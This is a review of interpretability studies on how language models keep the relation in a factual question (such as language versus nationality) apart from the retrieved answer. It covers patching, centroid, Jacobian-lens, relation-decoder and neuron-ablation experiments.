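Patching replaces the whole state at one position, so it moves everything the state contains. In September 2026, Wei and colleagues published a study that tries to separate two of those things, the request (the part of the state that specifies which fact to retrieve) and the content (the retrieved fact itself). In their experiments, the request is the country in a question about continents. The relation never changes, so the results concern how a request turns into an answer and apply to language and nationality only by analogy.

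Their main experiment fits the two parts in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct as follows:

1. Ask for the continents of six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe, and record the state at the final input token.
2. Average the states for each continent. The differences between the three averages define a plane, which serves as the measure of content.
3. Take two countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, and subtract one state from the other.
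4. Remove the part of this difference that lies in the content plane, along with a direction that encodes only whether a question asks for the first or second item in a list. Scale the rest to length 1.

Leaving out the list direction, the result is

r = unit[(I − P)(h(Kenya) − h(China))],

where h is the recorded state, P projects a vector onto the content plane, I leaves it unchanged and "unit" sets its length to 1. The vector r is the request direction for this pair of countries. If α is a state's distance along r from the midpoint between the two countries, then h − αr deletes the request and h − 2αr reverses it, from Kenya to China or the other way round.

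The researchers measured the damage by comparing the correct continent's score with the score of the other country's continent. They subtracted the largest damage caused by any of eight random changes of the same length. The test is strict because a direction counts only if deleting it does more damage than all eight random changes.

On 96 questions about new pairs of countries, in wordings not used to fit r, the direction identified the right country of the pair at every layer. But deleting or reversing it affected the answer only from layer 28 of 36 onward. The effect was strongest at layer 32, which is also Agarwal's subject onset in Qwen2.5-3B. Information about the country is therefore readable at the last position from the first layer, but it doesn't control the output until much later.

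Even at layer 32, the model still preferred the correct continent on all 96 questions after the request direction was deleted, though by a smaller margin. Reversing the direction changed its preference on 15 questions. Replacing the whole state with the other country's state changed it on all 96, so most of what a patch transfers at this layer lies outside the request direction.

The request and the content develop over overlapping layers. The request direction began to grow, relative to the length of the state, at layer 21, when the content already pointed to the right continent for 70% of questions. By layer 28, the content was right for 97%. This was also the first layer where deleting the request reduced the content measured at the top of the model. Wei and colleagues had chosen layer 32 in advance for the main version of this test, and at that layer only reversing the request clearly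 affected later content. They therefore conclude that the request can steer what the model retrieves, but do not claim that retrieval depends on it.

### The shift from request to content

A second experiment looked for a change in what the answer depends on. Each prompt listed two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. The researchers fitted one request direction for all pairs, again without the content plane. This direction was the average state for "first" questions minus the average for "second" questions. They tested it on 48 new countries in Qwen, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, comparing earlier and later layers chosen from previous data. The table shows how much more damage changing this direction did to the answer than the most harmful random change. A negative number means the random change did more harm.

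| Model | Request deleted, earlier layers | Request deleted, later layers | Content deleted, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.52 (layers 29, 31) | −0.16 (layers 32, 34) | 6.04 |
| Gemma | 3.28 (layer 24) | −0.15 (layers 25, 30) | 13.27 |
| Llama | 0.10 (layers 15, 24) | −0.01 (layer 28) | 8.28 |

In each model, deleting the request stopped mattering while deleting the content still did a lot of damage. Wei and colleagues describe this as a handoff. The request was still present in the later layers, where the states for "first" and "second" questions still differed along the same direction. Deleting the request at every layer from 32 to 36, instead of only at layer 32, removed just 0.2% more of the answer's margin, so Qwen was not simply repairing the damage after each deletion.

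However, the handoff depends on how the researchers define the request. When they fitted a separate direction for each pair of countries, as in the first experiment, deleting it in layers 32 to 36 of Qwen still did clear damage (about 3.1 on the same scale). These deletions were also about five times as long (80 units compared with 16), and the study did not compare the two directions at equal length. The safest reading is that Qwen stops depending on a general signal for "first" or "second" but may still depend on other information that identifies the requested country.

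Llama and Gemma also differ from Qwen in timing. In Gemma, content was already affecting the answer at layer 21, but deleting the request passed the researchers' consistency checks only at layer 24, so the two overlap and the request doesn't clearly come first. In Llama, the request was strong from the early layers to about layer 15 and then weakened. Deleting it didn't reliably change the answer over any sustained range of layers, and its small effect in the table depended on which countries the researchers used for fitting. The researchers ran the full single-country experiment only on Qwen, so the closest match to Agarwal's account comes from one model.

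Wei and colleagues fitted the content plane on questions with answers such as "Africa", then used it to shift questions that required "African". The shift moved the answer towards the other continent's adjective in all three models. It rarely worked when the prompt assigned the continents made-up code words, such as "dax" for Africa. The noun and the adjective therefore share some of their content before the model writes either one. If the same is true of "French" the noun, for the language, and "French" the adjective, for the nationality, the states for the two France questions could have most of their content in common, and researchers should look for the difference outside that shared content.

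The researchers tried to extend the work to another relation, the original language of creative works, with English, Tamil and French as the answers. Qwen, Gemma and Llama had all answered the continent questions on new countries perfectly, but accuracy on the 768 screening questions about languages was only 52%, and the researchers stopped before fitting any directions.

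## Why questions with the same answer end up close together

Rana grouped questions by the answer a model gave, right or wrong, so wrong answers did not end this test as they had ended Wei and colleagues' test with languages. As the states of these questions pass through the layers, those with the same answer gather in one region. This is the strongest evidence that a model's late states depend on the answer, and it seems to imply that the states for the two France questions can differ only a little.

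Rana's facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and have 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Of the eight relations, three have countries as answers (a person's citizenship, a town's country and a film's country), two have cities, two have languages and one has sports. Rana put the questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B and recorded the state at the last position after every layer. The models answered 48 to 67% of the plainly worded questions correctly.

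### Finding the nearest answer

At each layer, the centroid for an answer a is the average

c(a) = (1 / |Q(a)|) × Σ h(q), summed over the questions q in Q(a),

where h(q) is the state for question q and Q(a) is the set of training questions that the model answered with a. A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid for Chile. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half.

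For each test question, Rana looked for the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries:

â(q) = the answer a for which ‖W(h(q)) − W(c(a))‖ is smallest.

W stands for whitening, which keeps the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescales them to the same variance. Without this step, a few coordinates with very large values would dominate every distance. The nearest-centroid score is the share of test questions for which â matches the model's answer. Guessing would score about 4% for countries and 10% for sports.

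In every model, the score jumps within a single layer, between 47 and 71% of the way through the network.

| Model | Layer of the jump | Score one layer earlier | Score at the jump | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

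Two controls show how high the procedure would score without information from the model's states. When Rana paired each question with the answer to a different question, the score was 6 to 8%. When a vector based only on the question's spelling replaced the state, the score was 11 to 18%. Scores before the jump were already higher than both, perhaps because the model's states contain some information about a subject's name before the model retrieves the fact.

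Whitening could exaggerate the jump, so Rana also measured how tightly the original states cluster. The measure divides the average squared distance of the centroids from their common center by the average squared distance of the questions from their own centroid. It rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest value to its highest, mostly around the same layer, but it kept rising for about ten more layers. The answer therefore becomes identifiable suddenly, while the states continue to draw together. For sports, the nearest-centroid score jumped by only 7 to 19 percentage points, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer. The reason is unclear, because sports are the only answers in the set that are not names, but they also come from a single relation.

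### One centroid for several relations

Questions with the same answer often share a relation, so their centroid might reflect the relation. Rana therefore built each centroid from questions about one relation and tested it on the other relations with the same kind of answer. For example, Rana used a centroid for Argentina built from citizenship questions to identify the answer "Argentina" in questions about towns and films. At 90% of the network's depth, the score was 91% in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen, 90% in Gemma and 76% in Llama-3.2-1B. Centroids built from all relations scored 86 to 94%. Centroids built from plain questions worked equally well on reworded ones.

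The states also match the answer the model gives even when that answer is wrong. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer in only 61 to 75% of cases. When two models disagreed about a question, each model's state was usually closer to its centroid for its own answer than to its centroid for the other model's answer.

Rana concludes that a country's centroid is nearly the same whichever relation the question involves. The test doesn't establish that much. Suppose the whitened state for a question is the sum of an answer part u(a) and a relation part v(r), at right angles to each other. A centroid for answer b built from relation s is then u(b) + v(s), and its squared distance from the state is

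‖u(a) − u(b)‖² + ‖v(r) − v(s)‖².

The second term is the same for every candidate answer b, so it can't affect which centroid is nearest. The score would be perfect whether the relation part was large or zero.

The clustering measure is more informative, because differences between relations add to the scatter around each centroid. But it can be high even when the relations differ clearly. In the two-coordinate example, it would be 9, even though the sign of the second coordinate always identifies the relation. Rana did not train a probe to distinguish relations among questions with the same answer, so we don't know whether a probe could.

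Some evidence suggests that the states for questions with the same answer still differ in other ways. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if, when the same question is multiple-choice, the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state for near misses, and the fourth to eighth nearest for other wrong answers. A state close to the centroid for "Chile" can therefore still contain information about "Argentina" as the runner-up. Information about the relation could survive in a similar way, but this result does not show that it does.

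### Moving a state to another answer

To find out whether the model uses its position relative to the centroids, Rana changed the states of questions that it had answered wrongly:

h′ = h + c(right answer) − c(given answer).

At 90% of each model's depth, this move corrected 97% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, 94% in Qwen and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14 to 34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2 to 4%. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer usually produced that answer.

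Before the jump, moves towards the right answer succeeded in at most 1% of cases. These moves were much shorter than later ones because the centroids are closer together in early layers, so Rana lengthened them in Llama-3.2-1B. At the layer of the jump, a move equal to 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers. Before the jump, even a move equal to 44% of the state's length corrected at most 4%, no more than a random move did. Rana suggests that when the answer arrives from elsewhere in the prompt, it overwrites whatever the researcher added, but did not test this.

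Success in the last layers is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages, because a large change close to the output may produce the new word more or less directly. The failure before the jump and the comparison with random moves are better evidence that the model uses the centroids.

The moves do not show what happened to the relation either. If both centroids average over the same mix of relations, subtracting one from the other cancels the relation part, so the move would leave whatever the state contained about the relation unchanged.

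### An answer concept or a planned word

Questions in a group might end up close together because they share a concept, such as the country Argentina, or because the model is preparing to produce the word "Argentina". A model rates each token by comparing the final state with a fixed vector for that token, so in the simplest version of the second explanation, a centroid is little more than the vector for its answer. Rana ruled this version out by removing from every state its components along the vectors for all tokens in all 62 answer names, then rebuilding the centroids. At 90% depth, the scores fell by at most one percentage point.

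But the middle layers could represent a plan to produce a word in a different form from the word's output vector, and later layers could convert it into that vector. Rana acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish such a plan from a concept. The two nearly always occur together in these questions, since "Argentina" means the same country each time.

When the model answers both language questions and nationality questions with "French", the questions should form two groups if the states gather by concept, and one if they gather by planned word. Rana's data can't show which happens, because the relations in the cross-relation test always have the same kind of answer, and citizenship questions lead to "France" rather than "French".

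The opposite comparison, with one concept and two words, has given mixed results. Wei and colleagues' shift carried over from "Africa" to "African" but rarely to made-up code words.

### Why training brings the states together

At the top layer, training itself pulls questions with the same next word together. Training lowers −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the word y that actually comes next. Let u(w) be the output vector for word w. If we leave out the final normalization, the change to the top state that lowers this quantity fastest points along

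u(y) − Σ p(w) u(w), summed over all words w.

For both France prompts, y is "French", so training pulls both states towards the vector for "French" and away from the vectors for other words with high probability. Training doesn't reward the model for erasing the relation. The pull fades once "French" has nearly all the probability, regardless of where the state is.

This process can go much further in networks trained for a long time to sort inputs into classes. The top-layer states of each class gather at their average, which is called neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) examines this in language models. The usual conditions for neural collapse include classes of equal size and inputs that each belong to only one class. Ordinary text meets neither, because some words are far more common than others and most passages can continue in several ways. According to Rana's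 summary of the paper's results, language models move only part of the way towards collapse.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) adapts the theory to text with several possible continuations. In this version, texts with the same set of possible next words should have states that come together, though the states only have to match within a certain subspace. Sharing the most likely next word is not enough. If "The official language of France is" can also continue with "spoken" and "A person from France is" with "called", the theory does not predict that their states will coincide.

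A theory of the top layer can't explain a jump halfway through the network. The jump may happen because many parts of a model need to use the same information. An outside researcher makes this argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, requested on one of its own studies. If several components can produce a concept and several others can use it, the model doesn't need to learn a separate connection for every combination when they all share one direction for that concept. A model could then recall "France" for a person, a town or a film and use the same later layers to turn it into a word. This explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested.

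### One direction for each word

The Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces a way to read states in terms of words that the model might produce now or later. It is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector affects another. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts and many positions:

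J(ℓ) is the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over texts and positions t and t′, where t′ is t or a later position.

The matrix J(ℓ) approximates what all the remaining layers do to a state on average. Multiplying a state by this matrix and scoring the result as the model does at its top layer gives a ranked list of words.

For each token w, this amounts to a single direction in the space of hidden states,

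d(w) = J(ℓ)ᵀ u(w).

A token ranks higher when its direction has a larger inner product with the state, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also explains. (The preprint's direction includes the learned weights of the final normalization.) "French" has one direction and so gets one score per state, whether it means the language or the nationality. If that direction were (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example, both France states would get a score of 3. If a real model had separate internal directions for the language and the nationality, both could raise the score of "French", and the lens would show the same word for each.

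The rest of the list could still reveal the difference, since "spoken" or "language" might rank higher for one prompt and "citizen" or "person" for the other. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens yields only a collection of words, without showing how they fit together. We could not tell from a list with "French", "language" and "France" that "French" answers a question about language, since "language" and "France" might be there only because the prompt was about them. The ambiguity also depends on using words as labels. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes a method that finds directions from the states themselves and does not reduce "bank" to a single contrast between finance and rivers. However, "bank" was a word in the text the model was reading, not its answer.

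The lens identifies directions by the words they make more likely, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens mathematically as an expectation over the outputs that the model anticipates. Some of these directions do more than prepare the model to produce a word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the components of each state along the directions for "France" and "China", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answered prompts about France's capital, language and continent with the answers for China. It used the direction to represent the country that each question was about, even though it was not about to output either country's name.

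This was one of the more successful examples. Across 16 relations involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Exchanges tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the state, so a single word's direction may often miss part of what the model uses. The experiment also changed subjects rather than answers, and "Chinese", the new answer about language, is another word that can also be a nationality.

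### Two routes for one fact

The same study found that a model can use one fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the word's direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The pattern held across eight passages, although the name of the language was about equally visible through the lens in all the tasks.

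*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, interprets this as two routes for the same fact, one for routine language processing and one for reporting and flexible reasoning. But the researchers did not make the exchange within the passage itself, so the model may have continued in Spanish because it could still attend to the unchanged states there. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing the representation of a line's length at every position, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. The model then gave the wrong length when asked but still broke lines at the original width.

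These are two uses of one fact, not two senses of one word, but the result still matters for the French case. A model might derive the nationality from the country's name by a routine process but look up the language. Researchers could test this by swapping the directions for "France" and "Brazil" in both prompts. If the language answer changed to "Portuguese" while the nationality stayed "French", the two questions would depend on different information about the country.

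The France questions could also differ in a part of the model's state that the lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the word directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's states. The remainder includes information about syntax, among other things, but it had less influence on the answer in their tests. For 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as a country, they split the representation of that step into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word directions changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers.

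It is unclear how far this applies to a question as simple as what language people speak in France. When the researchers removed the strongest word directions from the states, the model scored about the same on some knowledge tests but much worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

The reviewer accepts the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a form that the lens can partly read, and reproduced the core findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer is less convinced by some of the more detailed claims about how this part of the state is organized, and warns that the lens will produce false positives. The reviewer also raises an alternative explanation that closely resembles the French problem. A model might have a general direction for "Frenchness" and get "Paris" by adding a direction for capitals, without first identifying France and looking up its capital.

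The reviewer considers this alternative unlikely. In Claude, swapping the directions for two countries took effect earlier in the network than swapping the directions for the two answers. If the model were using a general Frenchness direction, the two swaps should be about equally effective, but the reviewer did find this in some of the prompts examined in Qwen. If the alternative held for language and nationality, the two states would share the Frenchness direction and differ in the direction for the relation, so they would be close together but still distinct.

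### How long the relation lasts

Nobody seems to have tracked the relation through the layers while holding the answer word constant, so the evidence is indirect. Agarwal's vectors for changing the relation still work in late layers, but how well varies between models. In Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 77% in the middle layers to 59% in the late ones, while in Phi-2 it rose from 68% to 76%. Agarwal concludes that information about the relation persists but is overridden when it conflicts with an answer already in place. However, his experiments show only that late layers respond to added information about a relation, not that they retain the original information. The vectors may also just make words of the right kind more likely.

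In Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues found that deeper states at the last position reflect both the relation and the subject. Their method can't show whether the relation is still separate from the answer at that point, because even a state containing only "French" would restore the right output after damage to either part of the question.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of Popovič and Färber's relation probes fell from 91% to 87% when they used the combined attention state instead of separate attention heads. This suggests that the relation is easier to find in the heads' individual contributions than in their sum. The probes draw on heads from across the network, so their success doesn't show how late in the network the information is available.

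Some other evidence suggests that distinctions fade in the last layers. The differences that Gao and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues measured, between instructions and between reasoning steps, became less clear there. Wei and colleagues, however, could still detect in late layers whether a question asked about the first or second country, after that signal had stopped affecting the answer. Using the Jacobian lens, which lists words linked to a layer's activity, Gurnee and colleagues found that the next output word replaced words for intermediate ideas in roughly the last 8% of the network, but words can drop from the top of the list while the underlying information remains.

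The relation is unlikely to be erased completely, because a trace of it remains in the state unless a later layer adds its opposite. But the trace could become hard to notice if it stays the same size while the difference between answers grows. In Rana's models, the distance between the centroids for a right and a wrong answer was 3–5% of the state's length at one fifth of the depth and 42–49% near the top.

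Keeping the relation in the top layers at the last position would also do little to help the model predict later words. If the text continues after "French", the next position can still get the relation by attending to the word "language" in the prompt or to the middle-layer state at "is".

Researchers could test whether later layers remove information about the relation or only leave it small compared with the differences between answers. They could subtract the centroid for each answer word from the states of the matching language and nationality questions, then measure the remaining difference between the two questions at every layer. If the absolute size of that difference stays about the same while the answers move apart, the information about the relation is still there. If it shrinks to the level found between two wordings of the same question, later layers have removed that information.

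## Whether each relation has its own machinery

A model could use one set of components to find a country's language and another to find its nationality. Or it could answer both questions with a single mechanism that turns a country into its adjective. Either way, the output for France would be "French", so researchers have looked inside models for parts that serve one relation and not others.

### A formula for one relation

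The simplest description of how a model handles a relation is the linear relation decoder, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced for transformer language models in 2023. It replaces all the layers between the subject's state and the answer with one formula:

o ≈ βWs + b.

Here, s is the hidden state at the subject's last token after a middle layer, and o is the top-layer state from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and constant vector b, and β is a single number. To decode the language of France, we multiply the state at "France" by the matrix for languages, add the constant for languages, and see which word scores highest.

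Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of the relation. For each example i, they calculated the Jacobian J(i), which describes how small changes in s change o. Then they averaged over the examples:

W = average of J(i)

b = average of o(i) − J(i)s(i).

A formula built from one example is equivalent to a tangent to a curve. It matches the model at that example but becomes less accurate farther away, unless the model's own computation is close to linear.

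The formula's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word matches the model's. In GPT-J, it exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. For capitals it was 84 to 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt. For companies' chief executives it never rose above 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of them, so the model must find those names in a less linear way. Languages are among the easy cases. When Rohweder and colleagues fitted decoders to OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 92% for people's native languages and 100% for countries' languages, though they tested fewer than ten countries.

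Multiplying W by the number β corrects a systematic underestimate. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that moving from one subject to another changed the model's answer state 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. Setting β to 2.25 in GPT-J raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. With β at zero, only the constant is left, so every subject gets the same word, and faithfulness was 17%.

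They also ran the formula backwards to change the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used an approximate inverse of W to calculate the necessary change to the model's representation of him, then applied it. Such edits produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average, which suggests that the decoders capture something the model uses.

The decoders worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The subject's state therefore doesn't have to contain the relation, because the decoder's W and b supply it. But this does not show that the model has separate machinery for each relation. The researchers fitted a separate decoder for each of the 47 relations, and two of those decoders could be nearly the same.

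### Using one relation's decoder on another

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each decoder to the subjects of all 47 relations. For example, if a decoder that finds a landmark's country also gives the right country for sushi or paella, it is not specific to landmarks. The full test gives a grid of 2,209 scores, each recording how often a decoder gave the correct answer rather than how often it agreed with the model.

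Most decoders worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on a different one. The researchers then added relations they expected to overlap, for a total of 79. In GPT-J, decoders for relations with a country as the answer worked well on each other's subjects, which included landmarks, cities and people's names. Decoders for noun and adjective antonyms formed another group. Scores between groups with nothing in common were zero. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar groups.

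Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a broad property, such as "country of X", rather than a particular relation. The country group supports this more convincingly than some of their other evidence, because there are many possible countries and the subjects differ so much. Decoders for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics scored about 65% on one another's relations, but the only possible answers were "man" and "woman", so a decoder that always gave the same answer could have come close. Other overlaps have little to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" can begin with the same token. In one large group, the decoder only had to copy part of the subject, such as the name of the mathematician in the name of a theorem.

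The researchers also compressed all the decoders for the original 47 relations into one shared structure. The separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers, and decoders estimated from eight examples averaged 41% correct. The shared structure did better with fewer than a million numbers, but the researchers tested it on facts they had used to train it. On new facts from the 79 relations, it scored 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. When they left whole relations out of the training, it produced good decoders only for relations nearly interchangeable with one it had been trained on.

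If decoders extract broad properties, the model might answer language and nationality questions with one extractor for "the adjective of country X". This is only a hypothesis, since neither set of relations includes nationality. The larger set has a relation called "primary language spoken in a country", but it belongs to the country group, where every answer is the name of a country. It therefore maps French to France, the reverse of the question here.

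It is also hard to guess from meaning alone which relations will share a decoder. Christ and colleagues expected relations involving age to form a group, but the decoder for one age relation didn't work at all on the others. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of people such as actors and athletes.

Repeating the test with language and nationality would require countries whose language and nationality are different words, such as Brazil and Egypt. A decoder specific to the language relation should give "Portuguese" and "Arabic" for these countries, while one that extracts the country's adjective should give "Brazilian" and "Egyptian".

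### "French" before any question

Some evidence for a shared property comes from what a subject's state contains before the prompt names a relation. Rohweder and colleagues built an "entity lens", which works like the subject-dependent part of a relation decoder, but they estimated it from the neutral prompt "X is known for". The lens ranks the words that a subject's state makes more likely in that prompt.

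For 61 native French speakers, the lens gave "French" a median rank of 55 to 82 in the vocabulary, depending on which other people the researchers used to estimate the lens. In a second version, they first subtracted the states of eight reference people. The median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight spoke French and 665 when all of them were native speakers, because the subtraction then removed what the French speakers had in common. Converted into words, the subtracted part gave fragments of French vocabulary, such as "Une" and "fils", not the word "French".

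These people's states therefore seem to share a general French component, which raises "French" even without a question about language. It could help answer a nationality question in the same way. The data can't show whether the component reflects language or nationality, because the researchers sorted people only by native language and did not separate the French from other native speakers, such as French-speaking Belgians.

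The lens also predicted which relations have good decoders. Across 28 relations, the rank it gave the model's answer correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues infer that a relation is easy to decode mainly because the subject's state already makes the answer prominent. If they are right, much of what looks like machinery for a relation is information about the subject that the model can use for any question that requires it.

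### Swapping the parts of two decoders

To find out what part of a decoder determines which attribute becomes the answer, Rohweder and colleagues took apart the decoders for two relations and recombined their parts. Each decoder has a subject term, βWs, which differs from subject to subject, and a constant term, b, which is the same for every subject.

To see whether the constant or the subject term determines the relation, we can add the constant for capitals to Canada's subject term for largest cities. The result would be "Ottawa" if the constant determines the relation and "Toronto" if the subject term does. France would give "Paris" in either case, so the researchers used only the 22 countries whose capital and largest city differ and for which the model named both correctly. They ran the same test on the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes.

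| Constant term | Subjects | Correct with its own subject term | Correct with the other relation's subject term | Correct with no subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

An answer counts as correct if it is right for the relation that supplied the constant. After the subject term was replaced, the decoder still got 12 capitals right, 11 of which the intact decoder had also found. The number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the constant carries the relation and that the subject term is largely interchangeable.

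The subject term for sports gave the correct sport for 22 of the 24 athletes with its own constant, and the correct position for 21 of them with the constant for positions. Changing the constant must therefore have switched the answer from the correct sport to the correct position for at least 19 athletes.

The same calculation is much less conclusive for cities. The subject term for largest cities gave 12 largest cities with one constant and 12 capitals with the other, so the switch must have worked for at least two of the 22 countries. The subject term for capitals gave 12 capitals and 8 largest cities, which could be 20 different countries, so the switch may not have worked for any of them. A decoder that ignored the relation and always named a country's best-known city could get up to 22 right answers in total, close to the 24 and 20 observed. The real number of switches is probably higher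 than the minimum, because the decoders got some countries wrong for both relations, answering "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, for example. But the researchers don't report the number we need, which is how many countries switched.

The researchers checked that the result wasn't due to a lucky choice of examples. Across 500 constants estimated from other countries, the decoders averaged 10.7 correct capitals and 11.3 correct largest cities with their own subject terms, and 9.7 and 9.3 with swapped ones. The researchers chose β less independently, after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that included some of the same countries and all of the athletes.

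The source of the subject term also matters. A term estimated from a question about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, and the entity lens gave 7 capitals and 4 largest cities. The subject term therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of answer the prompt asks for, and it works best when taken from another question about cities.

Language and nationality are like sport and position in that the answers differ in kind, but like capital and largest city in that they are closely related. If their subject terms were interchangeable, the top-layer states for the two questions about any country would differ by

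o(language) − o(nationality) ≈ b(language) − b(nationality).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the country, so France, Brazil and Japan would all have the same difference between their two states, as in the two-coordinate example. For Brazil, that difference would be enough to change the answer from "Brazilian" to "Portuguese", while for France the top answer would be "French" with or without it. Researchers could test this by fitting both decoders on some countries and comparing the predicted difference with the real one on others.

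This picture is compatible with the results of Christ and colleagues. They moved whole decoders between different kinds of subject that called for the same kind of answer, whereas Rohweder and colleagues kept the subject and changed the question. A model could use much the same process across relations to extract attributes from a subject's state, and still have a separate signal for each relation that selects which attribute to give.

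### Neurons that respond to one relation

Decoders are approximations that researchers fit from outside the model. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for neurons dedicated to particular relations. A neuron here is a single number that a feed-forward layer computes. For each of 12 relations, the researchers compared prompts about that relation with prompts about the others, ranked neurons by how well their activity separated the two groups, and kept the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 2 7B. Most were in the middle layers.

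They then set these neurons to zero and asked the model about 50 new facts for each relation. Accuracy fell for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The new facts had different subjects and answers, so the neurons must have been helping with the relation itself, not just with particular facts. A neuron that only responds to the word "CEO" would also rank highly under this method. But disabling neurons found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in German, Spanish and French, which makes it less likely that they only detect English words.

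Disabling one relation's neurons often affected other relations:

- Disabling the neurons for a person's father also lowered accuracy for mothers. The two relations had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, but they also had many of the same subjects.
- Disabling the neurons for an athlete's sport did a lot of damage to questions about playing positions. The reverse was not true. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position.
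- Disabling the neurons for a star's constellation lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is in, perhaps because both involve location.
- Disabling the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the 7B model but made them worse in the 13B model.

In the 7B model, accuracy on the mother relation rose when the researchers disabled the neurons of any of five other relations, most of which have little to do with mothers. The two model sizes showed no consistent pattern, although both models had the same training data. Which relations share neurons may therefore depend partly on chance, such as the random values at the start of training.

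The neurons don't form a neat module either. Disabling 3,000 of them almost never reduced accuracy to zero. For 103 questions, the model still answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons disabled but failed with all 3,000 disabled. When the researchers disabled only the other 2,000, it failed on 25 of these questions. Most of the failures therefore required disabling both groups, so the neurons may partly substitute for one another. The model also tended to stay more accurate on facts that appear more often in a large public collection of text.

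None of the 12 relations concerns languages or nationalities. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues found tend to involve relations with the same kind of subject or the same kind of answer. Language and nationality questions about countries have the same subjects and often the same output words, so we should expect them to share many neurons, as the father and mother relations do. If disabling the language neurons that nationality doesn't share stopped the model from answering "Portuguese" for Brazil but not from answering "Brazilian", the language relation would have some machinery of its own.

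### Reading the relation from attention heads

Machinery specific to a relation could also be in the attention heads, which bring information about the relation to the last position. When Popovič and Färber restricted their probes to what the heads bring from the end of the subject's name, accuracy at choosing among five relations fell from 91% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words in the text.

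In a harder test with 16 relations, the probes' average F1 score fell to between 67% and 72% across four models. F1 combines the share of a relation's examples that a probe identifies with the share of its predictions that are right. Scores varied widely by relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to, but only 40% for the vague relation "part of".

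For each relation, Popovič and Färber took 1,000 pairs of subject and answer and counted how many relations link each pair in Wikidata. Paris and France, for example, are linked both because Paris is in France and because it is the capital. The more such links a relation's pairs had, the less precise its probe was. The researchers suggest that the model's state may represent several of these relations at once, in overlapping directions. If so, "France" and "French" would be a difficult pair, because language and nationality both link them.

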